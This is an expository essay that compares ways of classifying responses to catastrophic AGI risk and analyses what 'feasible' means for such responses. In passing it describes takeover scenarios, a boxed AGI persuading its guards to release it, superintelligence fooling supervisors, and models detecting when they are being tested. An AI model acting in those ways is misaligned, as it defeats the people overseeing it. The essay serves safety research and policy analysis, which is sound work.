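# Classifying proposed responses to catastrophic AGI risk by feasibility

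## Background: the risk, the responses and the people who rate them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of domains, including ones that are new to it. A chess program is narrow by comparison because it beats any human at chess but can do nothing else. Some researchers think AGI could cause a global catastrophe. They and their critics have proposed many responses, from bans and licences to training methods that give a system safe goals. Surveys and roadmaps sort these proposals into kinds, and many also identify which ones look promising or hopeless.

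The definition of AGI above comes from Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey that later ones have built on. Sotala and Yampolskiy treat the line between narrow AI and AGI as sharp for simplicity, without assuming that it really is. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, draw the line elsewhere and count a system as AGI if it can do most cognitive work as well as humans. Musser (2026) reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties.

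"Catastrophic" also needs a threshold, and the thresholds in use differ by orders of magnitude. Sotala and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more, and an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked about "severe harm", which began at 100 deaths or $10 billion. A method could greatly reduce harms of the size in *Expert Survey* and do nothing against the risk Sotala and Yampolskiy describe, so a good score on one scale does not imply a good score on the other.

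### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

Sotala and Yampolskiy give two arguments for catastrophic AGI risk. The first describes a gradual loss of control. AGIs could do most jobs better than people, so employers would have an economic reason to hand work over to them, one task at a time. Autonomous systems would make a growing share of decisions, and people would find it increasingly hard to replace them, even if the systems stopped obeying. The second argument describes a sudden jump in the number or intelligence of AGIs. A conceptual breakthrough might let an AGI run on far less hardware, so that existing computers could suddenly host many copies. AGIs on fast hardware might design even faster hardware, or they might pass a threshold beyond which they could improve their own software at increasing speed.

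Neither argument assumes that the machines would be hostile, because indifference is enough to create the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very capable system would not discover for itself that its goal was foolish or cruel. He and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro add that staying in operation, acquiring resources and becoming more capable serve nearly every goal. A powerful system with goals that leave people out would therefore tend to compete with people for what they need. Everitt, Lea and Hutter write in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, a 2018 successor to the Sotala and Yampolskiy survey, that when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. The obvious remedy is to give the machine better goals, but people have trouble stating what they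 value. For example, a system built to maximise the satisfaction of human preferences might alter people's brains until their preferences were trivially easy to satisfy.

Critics have disputed several of these steps. The computer scientist Toby Walsh points out that a dog thinking a thousand times faster would still lose at chess, and that self-improvement may run into diminishing returns. Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technologies, argues that specialised AI tools could become collectively superhuman without any agent among them pursuing long-term goals. Bostrom replies to such proposals that competition would push developers to make their tools more general. Everitt and colleagues find Walsh's objections far from conclusive, but they report little consensus on whether or when AGI will come, or what would follow.

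The case for working on responses requires only that the risk is not negligible. Cities put up earthquake-safe buildings even where earthquakes are unlikely. Sotala and Yampolskiy draw a comparison with asteroids, which people consider worth studying even though a high estimate of one civilisation-threatening impact per hundred thousand years implies a chance of only about 0.1 percent per century. The 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted gave a much higher figure for AI, on average a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 if nobody takes further measures. Saeri and colleagues stress that such figures summarise beliefs, and financial loss alone could meet their threshold for catastrophic harm.

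Which responses are feasible depends heavily on how fast AGIs gain power. In a hard takeoff, an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less. In a soft takeoff, AGIs also become far more powerful than humans, but slowly enough for people to react and correct mistakes. A response that works by trial and error needs a soft takeoff. But a soft takeoff could also be dangerous, because it would leave time for many competing AGIs to spread through the economy, and those least constrained by respect for human values might outcompete the rest.

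A takeoff can also begin soft and turn hard. Suppose that human insight is the bottleneck in AI development and that the automated part takes almost no time. Automating half the work then at most doubles the pace, but automating 99 percent of it can multiply the pace by a hundred. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that the slow early phase could create a false sense of security.

### What counts as a response

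A response is any proposed action, rule, institution or technical method meant to reduce the risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy divide responses into measures that society takes, external constraints on an AI system, and features of the system's design.

Licensing is a societal response. A government could license AI companies, as it licenses banks, or approve large training runs one by one, as regulators approve clinical trials. *The AI Regulator's Toolbox* describes both versions. Sandboxing is an external constraint in which developers confine an AI agent to a controlled environment so that its mistakes stay there. A written constitution is an internal constraint. Developers write a detailed description of values and rules in ordinary language, then train the model to follow it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists this approach among current lines of research.

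A constitution is a method of alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour, goals and values match what people intend. Casper and Mindermann note that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires systems to understand human values and intentions as well as adhere to them. The difference between behaviour and goals matters when judging a method, because a system might behave well in every test its developers run and still have goals that would lead it to act differently elsewhere.

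Sotala and Yampolskiy also say people often forget that making only some AGIs safe is not enough. A constitution that worked perfectly in one company's models would not restrain a model from a company that had not written one. This is a practical problem today. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced systems, and users can remove these models' safeguards fairly easily.

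### Classifying and rating

People who survey responses to AGI risk classify them by type and rate their prospects, often on the same page. "Sandboxing is an external constraint" is a classification, which a reader can check against the proposal. "A sandbox will hold a system more capable than the people who built it" is a rating. It is a forecast about machines that nobody has yet observed, and two people who agree on the classification may disagree about it.

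Some surveys classify measures without rating them. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, sorts measures from 13 documents into 23 subcategories. The project's website lists, for instance, 127 mentions of testing and auditing and 50 of monitoring after deployment. These counts show what people write about and are not evidence that auditing works better than monitoring. *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt (2025)* similarly cautions that the detail it gives a topic mostly reflects its writer's familiarity with it. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, Gavin's 2023 index of current research, includes five criteria for judging research groups, among them operational security and commitment to the common good, but gives no scores and puts a question mark in many entries instead.

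Sotala and Yampolskiy keep their summaries of the proposals fairly separate from their comments on them. They name the proposals they find most promising, but say they have no final answers. Description and evaluation are mixed in *AGI Safety Solutions Map*, which Alexey Turchin, a writer on extinction risks, built on their survey. Turchin divides solutions into simple ones, whose recipe people already know, and complex ones, but calling a solution simple also partly rates it. He says most simple solutions are weak and easy to carry out, while complex ones could be much stronger but may not be ready in time.

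### Who makes the surveys, and for whom

Most of the people who compile these surveys work in the field they describe, so they know the material, but some also have a stake in how it is judged. Sotala was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation with its own research agenda on AGI safety, and Yampolskiy was at the University of Louisville. Others are independent researchers, university groups, or large international teams with government backing.

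Surveys of the field are written partly for newcomers. Sotala and Yampolskiy wanted to give "newcomers and veterans alike" a map of the field, and the stated aim of the 2025 shallow review is to help new researchers learn their options and the standing criticisms of each. That review organizes some 800 links, but its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and the haste shows in places. A reader from one of the groups it covers reported that the titles listed for the group's work did not match any real papers and that a listed critique did not exist.

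Funders want to know where money will do the most good. The research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned Dickens's *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap* to find where another dollar or full-time worker would most reduce risk. *Peregrine Report 2025* (2025) gathered 208 project proposals from experts, and its team passed them to the OpenAI Foundation and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, among others. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 offers policymakers evidence but makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) notes. Turchin also wanted to help inventors, who can use a map to check whether an idea is new and use its empty cells to look for others.

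In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published Sotala and Yampolskiy's original report, which had 82 pages and more than 250 references. Sotala (2013), in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, called it the first comprehensive survey of the field. The journal version appeared online in December 2014 and in a 2015 issue, and Turchin's map followed in 2015. Panels of experts came later. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues polled specialists on governance practices. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reported 76 experts' judgments of 27 measures, and in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues published scores from 53 experts for areas of technical research. In June 2026 Saeri and colleagues published a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Its panel rated the risks and said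 who should deal with them.

Sotala and Yampolskiy judged ways to handle machines that did not exist, but ratings of sandboxes, constitutions and licences now apply to systems in use. As of December 2026, companies are deploying AI agents that carry out multi-step work with little or no human oversight, and Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee their own AI. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7 percent on a test that requires a system to infer the goals and workings of unfamiliar environments. It scored 99.9 percent with a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests.

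### What a wrong rating costs

When a response is rated too low, researchers and funders neglect it, and the mistake tends to go unnoticed because nobody does the work that would have exposed it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that without good rankings, money and attention will go to the most visible laboratories and the prevailing approaches instead of better work that gets less publicity. Their own ranking could also lead to neglect if people read it carelessly. Their experts rated eight research areas as highly important but judged that $10 million over two years would achieve little in them. A funder with $200 million who looked only at the combined scores might pass over the areas that need a large budget.

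A rating that is too high leads people to rely on something that fails. *The AI Regulator's Toolbox* warns that licensing might make regulators overconfident, and that firms could use their licensed status to promote harmful products. Safety testing carries the same danger. Some recent models show signs of detecting when they are being tested, which Casper and Mindermann say erodes trust in certain assessments. A developer who released a system because it had passed such a test would be worse off than one who knew the test was weak and kept other precautions.

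The speed of takeoff partly determines whether it is worse to rely on a method that fails or to dismiss one that would work. If AI gains power slowly, people can drop a disappointing method and return to one they had dismissed. If it gains power quickly, in a hard takeoff, they may not get another chance after a safeguard fails, and a neglected method that needs ten years of research cannot be ready in two years.

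One way to limit the damage is to back many methods at once. A commenter on *AI Safety Strategies Landscape* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2024) observes that some researchers' agendas seem hopeless to others, and argues that with so much uncertainty, a mixture of agendas is best for now. This is a reasonable hedge against neglecting a useful method, but it protects less against relying on a weak one because, as Turchin notes, several weak methods together do not add up to a strong defence.

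## How responses are sorted into kinds

Combining methods is a hedge only if the methods differ in kind, because similar methods tend to fail together. For example, an AGI that could persuade its guards to let it out of a box could probably also persuade them not to wipe its memory. So it matters which responses are grouped together, and different surveys group them differently.

### Who acts, and where the safeguard sits

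Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey sorts responses into societal proposals, external constraints and internal constraints. Governments, funders or the public carry out societal proposals, while the people who build an AGI put the constraints in place. External constraints surround the system, and internal constraints are part of it, such as its goals or a deliberate weakness that makes it easier to control. The three kinds have thirteen branches in total.

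| Kind | Branch | An example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Societal | Do nothing | Waiting, on the view that AGI is remote |
| Societal | Integrate AGIs with society | Property laws that humans and AGIs both have reason to uphold |
| Societal | Regulate research | Review boards that can restrict or forbid dangerous projects |
| Societal | Enhance human capabilities | Uploading, which means transferring a human mind to a computer |
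| Societal | Relinquish the technology | A ban on AGI or on more powerful hardware |
| External | Confinement | A virtual world that the AGI cannot leave |
| External | Enforcement | A community of AGIs that police one another |
| Internal | Oracle AI | An AGI that does nothing except answer questions |
| Internal | Top-down design | A system that applies a stated ethical theory |
| Internal | Bottom-up and hybrid design | An AGI that learns moral behaviour from rewards |
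| Internal | AGI Nanny | A mildly superhuman AGI that watches the world and holds back more advanced ones |
| Internal | Formal verification | A mathematical proof that a change to the code leaves the goals intact |
| Internal | Motivational weaknesses | Goals so easy to satisfy that the AGI gains little by seizing resources |

The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" come from Wallach and Allen, who write on machine ethics. A top-down designer starts from stated principles, such as Asimov's three laws of robotics or utilitarianism, and tries to build a system that implements them. A bottom-up designer tries to evolve or simulate the processes that produce human moral judgement. The line between the two approaches is blurred. Sotala and Yampolskiy count value learning as top-down, although a value learner works out what people want by observing them instead of following values written down in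 advance.

Several other responses could be classified differently. An Oracle AI is an internal constraint because its design keeps it from acting, but people would use it much like a boxed AGI, and its owners would feel the same temptation to set it free. Motivational weaknesses only make an AGI easier to control from outside, without improving its values. Enforcement is external to the AGI that misbehaves, but it works only if the enforcing AGIs have safe goals, so Sotala and Yampolskiy end up treating it as a way of implementing internal constraints. They also classify funding for safety research as regulation, although McGinnis argued for it as an alternative to regulation.

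"Do nothing" is a response only in a loose sense. The branch even includes the view that human extinction would not matter if better or more intelligent machines replaced us. That view belongs in a survey of the debate, but it amounts to accepting the catastrophe and does nothing to make it less likely.

Sotala and Yampolskiy say that the proposals they review are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The location of a safeguard is still useful to know because it suggests how the safeguard would fail. A box fails when the system gets past the barrier, a value learner when it learns the wrong values, and a treaty when somebody refuses to join. Someone combining methods could use the tree to check that they would not all fail in the same way.

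### What Turchin added in 2015

Turchin began his 2015 map as an illustration of this tree, then added three kinds to its original three: using AI to create safe AI, multi-level solutions, and a "meta-level" of general requirements that any theory of AI safety should meet.

A proposal by Omohundro shows why a category for AI that helps to create safe AI is useful. Omohundro wanted developers to begin with tightly restricted AGIs, prove formally that they would stay within their limits, and use them to design more capable systems. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss this plan in three places, under Oracle AI, formal verification and motivational weaknesses, because each covers part of it. Turchin's scheme could put the whole plan in one category.

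Multi-level solutions combine safeguards so that each covers gaps in the others. Turchin compares this to how a society raises a child, who learns from examples and rules, comes to understand the reasons for the rules, and knows that the police and neighbours are watching. He sketches an AI with a core of fixed rules, surrounded by an emulation of a human mind that makes high-level decisions and hands complex tasks to narrow AI tools. A separate emulation acts as a conscience and checks the decisions, which the system first tests in a virtual reality. Limits on self-improvement keep the system understandable to humans. The three-part tree has a place for each of these pieces, but classifying them separately would miss how they work together, which is the point of the design.

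The meta-level consists only of standards for judging responses, such as Sotala and Yampolskiy's demand that a solution cover nearly all AGIs.

Turchin's split between simple solutions (known recipe, mostly weak but easy) and complex ones (perhaps stronger, perhaps too late) is independent of the six categories. (He gave individual solutions labels such as "promising" as well, which are a separate matter.)

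This split ties together three things that can vary independently: whether people know how to carry out a solution, how hard it is to carry out, and how much it would achieve. Turchin's own example of a simple solution is "do not create any AI". Everybody knows how to refrain from building an AI, but getting every company and government to refrain is extremely hard. If they all did, there would be no AI to cause a catastrophe, so this simple solution is neither easy nor weak. Turchin wrote only that "most" simple solutions are weak, which allows for exceptions, but a reader who took "simple" to mean "feasible" would misjudge the first example.

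The split also goes out of date, because a complex solution becomes a simple one when a research project succeeds, even though the solution itself has not changed. A classification by who acts or where the safeguard is located does not have this problem.

### Local and global solutions

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) adds a distinction that none of these categories captures, classifying responses by whether they cover one AI or all of them. A local solution, such as a box, makes one AI safe, while a global solution, such as a worldwide ban, ensures that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. Most of the responses in the 2015 survey are local by this test.

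A local solution can become global if countries agree to use it everywhere, or if the first powerful AI that has it becomes the only power in the world and keeps other AIs from appearing. Bostrom calls such a power a "singleton".

Either route can bring dangers that the local solution did not have. Suppose an American team solves alignment and instructs its AI to stop all rival projects. Stopping a project in China could count as an act of war, and a government that learned of the plan in time might strike first. Turchin and colleagues conclude that people should choose a local solution partly by how it would spread. One option they favour is selling AI safety as a service, as antivirus companies sell protection. Developers would have their own reasons to buy it because it would let them control their AI. However, it would not stop a buyer from giving the AI a selfish or dangerous goal.

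They sort global solutions by how many superintelligent AIs result. Solutions that lead to no AI include international bans, deliberate slowdowns, destructive measures such as war and sabotage, and control of some scarce ingredient. The scarcest ingredient they name is chip factories, of which the world had about 200 when they wrote.

In solutions that lead to one AI, the first system prevents the rise of others or limits the harm they can do. It might gain that position through force, commercial success or skill at negotiation, or many countries might build it together. In solutions that lead to many AIs, the systems restrain one another. Turchin and colleagues compare this to an immune system that stops a single cancerous cell from growing without limit. This works only if the AIs gain from cooperating and can settle conflicts peacefully. It also helps if their goals vary, so that a mistake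 in one system's goals does not determine the whole outcome.

People cannot simply choose the number of AIs, because it depends on how fast AIs improve themselves. A slow takeoff gives rivals time to catch up. More competing teams would also tend to produce more AIs, but may increase the risk. Bostrom and colleagues modelled a race between teams and found that the overall risk was smaller with fewer teams. When there are many teams, it is more likely that some will take very few precautions.

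The number of AIs is also not a clear-cut basis for sorting. Turchin and colleagues add a group in which humans are part of the AI, for example through brain implants or uploading, which has nothing to do with counting. They list Drexler's collection of specialised AI services under "one AI" because no separate agents compete within it, but they put a similarly diffuse "AI medium" at the far end of "many AIs", as an almost infinite number of them. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already noticed the underlying problem that there may be no natural distinction between one AGI spread over many machines and a collection of many AGIs.

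Sorting by reach groups familiar proposals differently. The AGI Nanny was an internal constraint in 2015, grouped with formal verification, but became a one-AI solution in 2019, grouped with plans for the first AI to take over the world. Mutual policing moves from the external constraints to the many-AI group, and uploading moves from the societal proposals to the proposals for putting humans inside AI.

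### Tags, clusters and a policy map

Some responses fit more than one kind, so newer schemes let a response have several labels. The 2025 shallow review by Arb Research arranges technical safety work in a tree but allows the same work to appear in more than one place. It divides the work into roughly 70 "research agendas". *Methodology*, the review's account of its procedures, explains that people may share an agenda because they have similar methods, similar aims, or simply the same leaders and collaborators.

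Each agenda has a theory of change, a short account of how the work would reduce risk if it succeeded. Many also have tags for the general approach, such as engineering, and for the target case, which is how optimistic the agenda's assumptions about the difficulty of the problem seem. Another tag names the core problems the agenda could help with. The compilers describe these tags as their best guesses.

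Their main division has already changed once. In 2024 they separated work on controlling AI from work on understanding it. In 2025 they separated black-box methods, which deal with a model's behaviour, from white-box methods, which look inside the model. They say the scheme is specific to its year and will need to change in later years. They also tried having an AI derive categories from the papers, but the results were not very good.

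The core problems come from a list that the researcher David Dalrymple published in 2023. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives thirteen of them and the number of agendas that might help with each. Twenty-nine agendas address the danger that goals learned in training fail to carry over to new situations, 26 the danger that a superintelligence fools its human supervisors, and 24 the difficulty of specifying human values. Only three address the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first.

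This is the gap between local and global solutions again. One of the three agendas tries to make safeguards in open-weight models hard for users to remove. The review leaves out policy and legislation, where one would expect to find most attempts to restrain other developers, so the low count does not show that people are ignoring the problem.

The MIT team started with individual measures instead of fixed categories. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, they report extracting 831 mitigations from their 13 documents. They grouped the mitigations from four of the documents, looked at what did not fit, and revised the groups over three rounds. The resulting subcategories fall into four categories: governance and oversight, technical and security controls, operational processes, and transparency and accountability.

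The team also tried grouping mitigations by stage of risk management, by the actor involved and by the risk addressed. They settled on grouping them by both the stage in a system's life and whether a measure targets the technology or the people around it, though they think the rejected groupings could be useful too. Grouping by risk would have been difficult because many mitigations came with no statement of which risk they were meant to reduce.

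The final scheme covers 815 of the 831 mitigations, or 98 percent, but some of its categories are so loose that this coverage is less impressive. The "risk management" category holds 125 mitigations, including both a formal method of hazard analysis and the checks a company makes before buying AI software. The team acknowledge that they gave up some coherence for breadth, and that where they drew the boundaries affects how common each kind of mitigation appears to be. Aligning models with human values, which takes up most of the internal branch in the 2015 tree, is one small subcategory in this scheme, and the documents rarely mention it.

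Lawmakers also have reason to want a classification. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, complain that the media call all of them "AI legislation", whether they deal with faked images or rogue AI. They suggest asking which harm a measure addresses, how it intervenes, and which actor it targets.

They distinguish six harms, from disinformation to psychological harm. The actors form a chain of seven stages: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, companies that deploy applications, supporting platforms, and end users. For the design of an intervention, they offer lawmakers seven considerations rather than fixed categories, including whether a measure prevents harm or responds to it, whether it weakens attackers or strengthens defences, and whether anyone can enforce it.

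The scheme separates Colorado's AI Act, which deals with biased decisions, from California's SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The press has described the two laws in much the same terms. But Curl and Rozenshtein put catastrophic risk under "security threats", together with phishing emails and stolen chat histories, so a reader interested only in catastrophe would have to subdivide that category.

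Some schemes sort writings instead of proposed responses. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, separates work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options and work that recommends policies. This helps a reader find the literature on licensing, but it puts licensing and a pause on development in the same category, as policy recommendations.

### Two hard cases

How a response is classified depends a lot on the scheme used. Two examples are a written constitution that developers use in training and a law that restricts how far or how fast AI systems may improve themselves.

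| Scheme | Constitution used in training | Legal duty to limit self-improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | Internal constraint, partly top-down and partly bottom-up | Societal proposal that may demand an internal constraint |
| Turchin and colleagues | Local | "No AI" if it is a worldwide ban, "many AIs" if it only slows growth |
| Arb Research | Black-box safety | Out of scope |
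| *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* | Technical control, and also transparency if the developer publishes it | Whatever the law requires of companies |
| Curl and Rozenshtein | No place unless a law requires one | Preventive measure against security threats, aimed at model developers |

The constitution appears to be an internal constraint, but it could fit more than one branch. The document is top-down because people write the principles first, though the training can be bottom-up, since developers may reward the model for good behaviour and leave it to work out the pattern. A constitution that consisted mainly of forbidden actions would resemble the survey's "legal machine language", in which governments could write laws for engineers to program into robots. Sotala and Yampolskiy class that idea as a motivational weakness. The choice of branch matters because they judge these branches very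 differently.

Turchin's 2015 map already included an "AI constitution", which would draw on existing criminal law and a set of rules far more complex than Asimov's. A specialised AI would check beforehand how the rules might go wrong. This check could equally be classified as using AI to create safe AI.

Arb Research gives constitutions a separate entry, with engineering as the approach and an average target case. According to the theory of change, a constitution gives developers a standard to train towards and a way to measure how far a model departs from it. The only core problem listed is that human values are fragile and hard to specify, so a reader looking for agendas on goals failing to carry over to new situations would not find constitutions among them. Yet whether a model keeps to its constitution in unfamiliar situations is one of the main things a developer would want to know.

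The duty to limit self-improvement is harder to classify, because a law and what it requires can be different kinds of safeguard. The law itself is a societal proposal, because a legislature enacts it. It would normally count as regulation, though an outright ban on the research would be relinquishment. The law might require developers to build a system that consults humans before it changes itself. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-author Pitt suggested such a system, and Sotala and Yampolskiy list it as an internal constraint. The law might instead require developers to restrict the system's access to computing power, which would be an external constraint.

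Turchin and colleagues discuss a ban on self-improving agents under "no AI". The label fits badly, because the ban would still allow every other kind of AI, including the AI Nanny, which they define as not improving itself. They list slower growth among the ways to end up with many AIs, since it keeps rivals close together. A law that forbade self-improvement would therefore fall into a different group from a law that only slowed it. A purely national law is neither local nor global, because it covers more than one AI but not all of them. Turchin and colleagues suggest that similar bans in the most developed countries might substitute for a global one.

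Arb Research's review has no entry for the legal half of a duty to limit self-improvement, but it has one for research on how a system could modify itself without losing its goals. The MIT team treated laws similarly, extracting mitigations from them just as they did from voluntary frameworks. One of their 13 documents was SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. Their database would list a duty to limit self-improvement as a set of actions for companies, sorted the same way whether they were legally required or voluntary.

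Curl and Rozenshtein's scheme is the most useful here because it shows choices that the other schemes hide. The government could place the duty on model developers directly or enforce it through chip makers and cloud providers. Enforcement through these suppliers can reach developers whom the courts cannot, but it is less targeted. Curl and Rozenshtein also ask whether anyone can observe compliance. An inspector can check whether a shipment of chips crossed a border much more easily than whether a company's internal practices match its promises. This matters because a system could improve itself entirely inside one company.

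### How the boxes decide what gets compared

People tend to compare a response with the others in its category. A ban on self-improving agents looks moderate under "no AI", where the other responses include a nuclear attack on AI research centres, but it looks drastic among Curl and Rozenshtein's measures for model developers, alongside transparency reports, outside audits and liability for damage.

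The two schemes also classify constitutions differently. The 2015 tree groups them with Asimov's three laws and value learning, as alternative answers to what an AGI should want. In the MIT taxonomy they are one technical control among many, and a company might compare them with measures unrelated to values, such as better security.

Readers who rely on a single classification may miss comparisons with the responses it leaves out. A funder who relied on Arb Research's review would not weigh a constitution against a law, because the review contains no laws. A legislator who relied on Curl and Rozenshtein's map would be unlikely to consider constitutions. The three-part tree and the division into local and global solutions can include both, but it may be a mistake to treat them as alternatives, because a law can be a means of enforcing a rule in a constitution. For example, a legislature could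 require developers to train their models on a rule against self-modification.

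## What "feasible" means

A law could enforce a rule that developers also train into their models, but knowing how the two fit together does not show whether either is feasible. Part of the difficulty is that a single label like "feasible" cannot distinguish between different kinds of doubt. Sotala and Yampolskiy count both regulation and AGI confinement among the most promising responses for the medium term, without defining "promising". Skeptics may doubt that governments will agree to regulation, or that confinement would hold a system cleverer than its guards.

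### Six questions about a response

The word "feasible", or a label like "promising", can refer to at least six different questions. For each question, some responses do well on it but badly on another.

| Notion | What it measures | A response that does well | Where it does badly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical feasibility | Whether people can build the response or carry it out at all, with the knowledge and time they have | Closing every advanced chip factory | Political feasibility |
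| Political feasibility | Whether the actors whose consent is needed would adopt it and keep to it | A voluntary pledge that sets no limits | Effectiveness |
| Effectiveness | How much it reduces the risk if people carry it out | A proof that an AGI with safe goals will keep them | Technical feasibility |
| Sufficiency | Whether it would remove the risk by itself, including the risk from developers who do not adopt it | A working AGI Nanny | Desirability, because it would watch everyone |
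| Tractability | How much progress a given amount of extra money or work would bring | More tests for dangerous capabilities | Sufficiency |
| Desirability | How good the result would be, side effects included | Citizen panels on AI policy | Political feasibility |

Effectiveness and sufficiency are easy to confuse. A proof that one AGI will keep its safe goals might be highly effective, but like any other purely local solution, it would be insufficient.

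Tractability depends on how much additional money would achieve, which is why O'Brien and colleagues asked their experts about a fixed budget. Tractability is low both for a response that nobody knows how to begin and for one that developers have already carried out in full, because another million dollars would achieve little in either case.

The example of citizen panels comes from Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*. In mid-2024, they asked 29 European policymakers, researchers and other specialists to rate statements about future AI policy for probability and desirability on separate five-point scales. The experts tended to think that desirable policies, such as more citizen participation, were less likely to happen. A single scale from bad to good would have hidden this gap between desirability and probability. The panel was small and included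 very few people from industry, so its particular ratings carry limited weight.

Ojanen and colleagues describe these policies as both less probable and less feasible, as though probability and feasibility went together, and many philosophers would object to that assumption.

### The chance of success if someone tries

In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) suggest that an action is feasible if the agent would have a reasonable probability of success conditional on trying. By this standard, an action can be feasible even if it is very unlikely to happen. Their example is a father who could easily go to his daughter's hockey game but is so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed. Mere possibility, however, is too weak a standard. No law of nature prevents someone with no medical training from performing a delicate brain operation successfully, but it would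 be odd to call this feasible, since such a person would not have a reasonable chance of success.

An AI company that says it cannot pause its own research may be able to do so simply by deciding to. If so, a pause is feasible for it, however unlikely.

*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) refines this idea with two tests, both quoted in *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017). The first is a yes-or-no test, which an outcome passes only if the action that would bring it about is compatible with every hard constraint. The second compares outcomes. One outcome is more feasible than another if an agent who tries to bring it about is more likely to succeed, given the soft constraints.

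Hard constraints, such as the rules of logic and the laws of nature, rule an outcome out. Some are temporary. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, gives the example of a construction project that needs more money or workers than anyone could obtain. Soft constraints, such as an entrenched institution or a hostile culture, only make success less likely, and people can weaken them over time. A fixed deadline can be a hard constraint on a slow research project, and unpopularity with voters is a soft constraint on a licensing law.

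Lawford-Smith also puts the two tests into symbols. An outcome O is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if some agent has an available action A for which

P(O | A) > 0

that is, the probability of O given A is above zero. The degree of feasibility is the same conditional probability for the best available action. Using the best action matters because a poor attempt says little about what an agent can do. To judge whether someone can break a window, one asks what would happen if they threw a brick at it, not if they stared at it.

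She argues that the graded version is much more useful. Almost anything has some chance of happening, so a strict yes-or-no test rules out very little. Winning ten lotteries in one day is possible, for example, and Southwood uses it in *The feasibility issue* as a counterexample to accounts that rely on possibility alone. The yes-or-no test is still useful for discarding impossible proposals, but showing that a proposal is impossible takes more than an opinion that it will fail.

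The political theorist David Wiens disputes the line between hard and soft constraints. He argues that money, institutions and motivation may all be changeable, but only within limits, and that effort put into changing one thing is not available for another. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies that some economic or institutional limits are hard, but this does not make all such limits hard. He gives the example of American healthcare, arguing that the United States has the resources for a cheaper and fairer system, and that persuasion and bargaining could overcome the political culture and vested interests that stand in the way.

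Wiens's point about competing uses of effort still matters when rating a long list of responses, because each may be feasible on its own even if the whole list is not. If ten safety agendas each need 100 experienced researchers and only 300 exist, a rater could correctly call every agenda feasible, but a funder who tried to staff all ten would fail. Hamlin calls the missing property "co-feasibility". Silva prefers to judge each goal separately before asking which ones fit together. He compares this to a person deciding whether they can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday without first checking that they could also make every other dish they like. Both approaches can work if people do not treat a set of separate ratings as a plan to pursue every response at once.

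Ratings also depend on what people know. Hamlin notes that space flight was infeasible relative to the knowledge of the early twentieth century, although it broke no law of nature. A rater who calls an AI safety method infeasible should therefore say whether it conflicts with a permanent limit or nobody yet knows how to do it.

### Feasible for whom?

An outcome can be easy for one agent to bring about and nearly impossible for another. Lawford-Smith observes that Kim Jong-un could easily lift North Korea's restrictions on leaving the country, whereas Australia has little power to take in North Korean immigrants while those restrictions remain. In her account, an agent's own unwillingness never makes an action less feasible for that agent, but other people's unwillingness can, because it is part of the agent's situation.

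A pause in AI development may be feasible for a company but barely feasible for the campaigners who want that company to pause. A survey that calls a pause infeasible without specifying for whom may excuse the company for not pausing when it could simply decide to.

However, the definition based on trying has a gap. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* argues that simply assuming agents try misses many ordinary judgements about what keeps them from trying. *On the Notion of Political Feasibility* (1975) argues that people use "political feasibility" much less precisely than technical or economic feasibility. It defines a feasible proposal as one that satisfies all the relevant constraints, which leaves open whether unwillingness is one of them.

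Southwood discusses an extreme hypothetical case in which the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a severe phobia of jellyfish that he cannot bring himself to enter the water to save someone. He would succeed if he tried, so the rescue is feasible under the definition, but many people disagree. A company whose investors would replace any director who attempted a pause is hard to place between the lazy father and the phobic swimmer.

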